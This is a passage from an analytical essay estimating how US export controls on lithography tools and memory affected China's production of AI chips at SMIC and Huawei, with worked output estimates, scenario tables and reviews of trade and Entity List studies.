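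SMIC had certainly begun selling 7 nm chips by July 2022 and may have begun as early as July 2021, according to Gregory Allen, quoted in an issue brief by ICLE, an American law and economics think tank. SMIC was therefore three to four years behind TSMC. In *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, TechInsights expected SMIC's capacity to make these chips to be "very limited" because they are difficult to make without EUV.

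SMIC's progress then slowed. More than three years after those first sales, its best process was still in the 7 nm class. Lee (2026), in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, reports SemiAnalysis's view that Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro performed like the chips in three-year-old flagship Android phones at its launch in late 2025. If SMIC needed EUV to go further, one would expect this slowdown. But SMIC also lost access to other American tools in October 2022, and its earlier steps from 28 nm to 7 nm had followed a path that TSMC and Samsung had already proven.

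TSMC was using its 5 nm process by 2020. If SMIC had received EUV machines and stayed three to four years behind TSMC, it would have had a 5 nm process in 2023 or 2024, when demand for AI chips was taking off. An EUV machine delivered in 2019 would have made mostly phone processors at first, but SMIC could have used those years to learn how to run it.

### The precedent of older chips

Miller's best analogy is with older chips, for which China could generally buy the tools it wanted. Chinese capacity for these chips grew four times faster than world demand between 2014 and 2025 and is now about half of the world total, according to Shivakumar and colleagues at CSIS. Miller imagines roughly the same sequence for advanced chips, with China buying foreign machines partly with state money and capacity growing faster than the market.

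The analogy with older chips has limits. Their manufacturing processes change little from year to year, so a newcomer can catch up by learning a known method and building more fabs, whereas TSMC introduces a new leading-edge process every few years. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* warns against using anecdotes about solar panels and electric cars to decide what would have happened under different controls. That warning also applies to older chips, though they are a closer match.

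CXMT may be a better guide. It could buy most of the tools for ordinary memory, though not EUV. It has become a major producer in a difficult part of the industry, but that took ten years and it still ranks only fourth.

Miller also points to older chips to argue that SMIC would have discouraged Western investment. That is plausible for 2019 to 2022, when chipmakers could not yet count on an AI boom, but less so for 2026, when a company can sell any spare advanced capacity. Western governments might also have responded with larger subsidies. If Western companies had invested less, though, China's share of world output would have risen even if China had made no more chips.

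### How large the effect could be

The largest published estimate of Huawei's lost output is the figure from SemiAnalysis of over 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM. At 0.79 H100-equivalents each, those chips would equal about a sixth of Nvidia's output this year:

5 million × 0.79 ≈ 3.95 million H100-equivalents

3.95 million ÷ 23 million ≈ 17%

SemiAnalysis estimated what Huawei could make with unlimited HBM if SMIC still had no EUV and the other tool controls remained in force. The estimate therefore does not show what SMIC would have made with better machines. Even as an estimate of output with unlimited HBM, it is probably too high, because SMIC seems to have too few wafers.

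A rough calculation can remove the tool limit instead. Suppose that EUV had allowed SMIC to make a chip like Nvidia's H100 by 2026. The H100 has a single logic die of 814 square millimetres, and TSMC makes it on a 5 nm-class process. About 63 such dies fit on a wafer. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, half the illustrative rate used earlier for SMIC, 44% of them would work. If 75% of packages survived assembly, as in Huawei's case:

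63 × 0.44 × 0.75 ≈ 21 H100-equivalents per wafer

A wafer of Ascend 950s provides about 12 after the same packaging losses. Better machines would thus raise the computing power from each wafer by about 70%. That is a useful gain, but a much larger increase in output would have to come from more wafers. If SMIC gave AI chips 20,000 wafers a month, roughly all the advanced capacity it seems able to use today, the result would be:

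20,000 × 12 × 21 ≈ 5 million H100-equivalents a year

That is 22% of Nvidia's output. But each H100 needs 80 gigabytes of HBM, so 5 million would need 400 million gigabytes. The Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese HBM in 2026 would contain only about 23 million gigabytes.

Since the first case keeps the memory controls, CXMT would have to close that gap. Suppose better tools had raised its HBM yield from about 25% to SK Hynix's 70%, which is generous because CXMT's inexperience also lowers the yield. Chinese suppliers would then provide about 64 million gigabytes of HBM, enough for 800,000 chips like the H100. With the Ascends that use other memory, Huawei's total would be about 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

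| Fabs in 2026 | Memory in 2026 | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | As forecast | 880,000 | 3.8% |
| With EUV | Chinese HBM output nearly tripled, other memory as forecast | 1.6 million | 7% |
| Without EUV, at SemiAnalysis's capacity | Unlimited HBM | 3.95 million | 17% |
| With EUV, 20,000 wafers a month for AI chips | Unlimited HBM | 5 million | 22% |

The second row is the closest to a world in which only the tool controls are missing, but production in that world could have been higher. CXMT could have given HBM a far larger share of its wafers, and SMIC might have built many more production lines if it had been free to buy every type of machine since 2018.

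To be a close second, SMIC would presumably need to make at least half as much as TSMC makes for Nvidia, or 11.5 million H100-equivalents. That would take about 46,000 wafers a month used only for AI chips, and 40 times as much Chinese HBM as this year's Ascend chips contain. Tools alone would very likely not have got China to that level by 2026, but a doubling or tripling of its output is much more plausible.

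### With no controls at all

The foundry and chip controls probably raise the number of AI chips made in China, even though they reduce the number China can use. Without them, Huawei would have had little reason to leave TSMC. SemiAnalysis says China has "all the incentive in the world" to move as much production as possible to TSMC.

Chinese buyers would probably have stayed with Nvidia too. It far outsold Huawei in China in early 2025 with weakened chips, and would presumably have led by more with its best ones.

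SMIC might therefore have had EUV machines but few large AI dies to make with them. China would have had much more computing power, since it could have imported it. Huawei might have sold more and better Ascends, but TSMC would have made the dies for many of them. SemiAnalysis wrote that without controls "the Ascend ramp would be fully realized", which could be true of Huawei's sales but not of Chinese fabs' production.

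Chinese policy could have changed this outcome. Beijing already wanted its own chip industry before 2018, and SMIC would have been a more attractive supplier with EUV than it was without it. The government could have paid Huawei to use SMIC or ordered state companies to buy chips made in China. But this might not have worked, since for years SMIC itself preferred American machines despite official pressure to buy Chinese ones. Chinese fabs would probably have made few AI chips until at least 2024 in this scenario, much as they did in reality, and it is very uncertain whether they would have passed today's output by 2026.

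So someone can believe that tool controls reduced China's production and also doubt that American policy as a whole did.

### If China had been refused immersion machines too

SMIC makes its 7 nm chips with immersion DUV machines, so blocking sales of these as well as EUV machines would have hurt much more than blocking EUV alone. The effect would have depended on the date, because by 2019 SMIC already had immersion machines for its 28 nm and 14 nm chips, and AI chips do not need many. On the cautious assumptions used earlier, one machine can print every layer of about 870 wafers a month at 7 nm, so four could print the roughly 3,450 wafers a month needed for a million Ascend 950s a year.

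SMIC might therefore still have been able to make AI chips under a ban on new sales from 2019, if it had moved machines over from other products and kept them running. But it would have had far fewer machines for phone processors, and SMIC learned to run its 7 nm process partly by making those. A ban that also covered servicing and spare parts would have made it much harder for SMIC to keep making AI chips.

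China would have had to wait a long time for its own replacements for ASML's machines. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history to forecast commercial-scale immersion machines in the mid-2030s and EUV machines in the late 2030s. ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. A complete ban might have sped up the Chinese immersion machine by forcing fabs to help develop one years earlier, but probably not by enough to replace ASML's machines before 2026.

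A ban imposed now would come when China already has about 350 ASML immersion machines in operation, according to *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer on chipmaking. Those machines could print far more 7 nm wafers than Huawei's AI chips need. On 4 December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed the MATCH Act among legislation on the way. The Senate version would end both sales and servicing of the ASML machines.

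### What trade data can show

Economists have tried to measure the effects of the controls by comparing products or companies that the controls hit with similar ones that they did not, a method called difference-in-differences. If the two groups moved in parallel before the controls, the later change in the second group can be used to estimate how the first would have changed without them. None of the studies below measures the output of AI chips.

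The most relevant trade study is *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), by economists at the European Commission's research service. It compares exports to China of products covered by the American controls with exports of other products and exports to other countries, using monthly data from seven economies for 32 chip-related product categories between January 2017 and August 2024. American chip exports to China fell by about 21%. American exports of chipmaking equipment showed no statistically significant change, but equipment exports from the other economies rose by 66.2%, or about $11.45 billion a year. The rise was 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan.

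According to these figures, the controls had increased China's purchases of foreign equipment by mid-2024. Part of the increase must be stockpiling of equipment that fabs would have bought later anyway. The trade categories also do not separate advanced immersion machines from older ones, so the study cannot show whether China got equipment of the same quality.

Two other studies found larger losses. Hayakawa (2024), in *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations*, used monthly worldwide data from January 2018 to September 2023 and found that the October 2022 rules significantly reduced American exports of chipmaking equipment to China. *Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China*, from the South Korean state research institute KIEP, reports that China's equipment imports fell 32.5%. The decline was greatest in regions with advanced fabs and foreign-owned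 plants such as Samsung's. Imports from the Netherlands rose.

Timing may explain much of the disagreement. Bonnet and colleagues found that other countries' equipment sales did not rise strongly until about eight months after new controls, so a study that ends in 2023 misses most of the rebound.

Bonnet and colleagues also found no large or lasting fall in China's share of world chip production. The share dipped slightly after the rules of October 2022 and November 2023 but rose sharply during 2023. It covers every kind of chip, and most Chinese chips are older types that the controls barely affect, so it is weak evidence of how the controls affected Ascend production. The analysis also has no comparison group.

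### Listed firms and their patents

Other studies follow companies that Washington put on the Entity List. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) examined 149 listed Chinese firms with enough financial data from 2012 to 2024 and compared them with similar unlisted ones. The three researchers work at MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government. On average, listing reduced revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%. The loss of revenue grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth, and it appeared sooner among electronics and computer firms than in other industries.

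These effects are very large, but they can't be applied to SMIC. The average listed firm in the sample had about 640 employees and annual revenue of 700 million yuan (roughly $100 million) before it was listed. SMIC takes in about thirty times that in a quarter, and its revenue is at a record almost six years after its listing. If SMIC had lost 58% of its revenue, it would otherwise be taking in 2.4 times as much, and no other evidence suggests that. The study also leaves out controls on particular products, such as the October 2022 rules on chipmaking machines.

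Studies disagree on whether being put on the US Entity List makes Chinese companies less innovative. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), compared 182 listed firms with similar ones in a sample of about 28,000 Chinese companies that file patents. Listing reduced a firm's patents by 9.9%, or by 14.0% after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, by Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), found that listing increased both patent applications and research spending among companies traded on China's stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022.

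A 2007 American rule allows a cleaner comparison. It restricted exports to China of certain products with military uses, after Washington dropped 18 product categories from the draft list. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. The affected firms' imports of the restricted products from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other countries did not fully replace American suppliers. But the firms' research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Their Chinese suppliers' patent applications related to the restricted products more than quadrupled.

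Han, Jiang and Mei offer a way to reconcile some of these results. They found that sanctioned Chinese firms and their customers became less profitable and less innovative, while companies further up the supply chain became more productive and did more original research. In chipmaking, SMIC and Huawei would lose and toolmakers such as Naura, whose sales have grown, would gain.

Even with a better study of this kind, it would be hard to establish how many AI chips China lost to the controls, because the method needs a group of similar companies that the controls did not affect. SMIC was the only Chinese foundry selling 7 nm chips when the October 2022 rules were issued, and those rules covered every advanced fab in the country. Samsung and Intel are the nearest foreign comparisons, but neither had Huawei as a customer with no other foundry to use.
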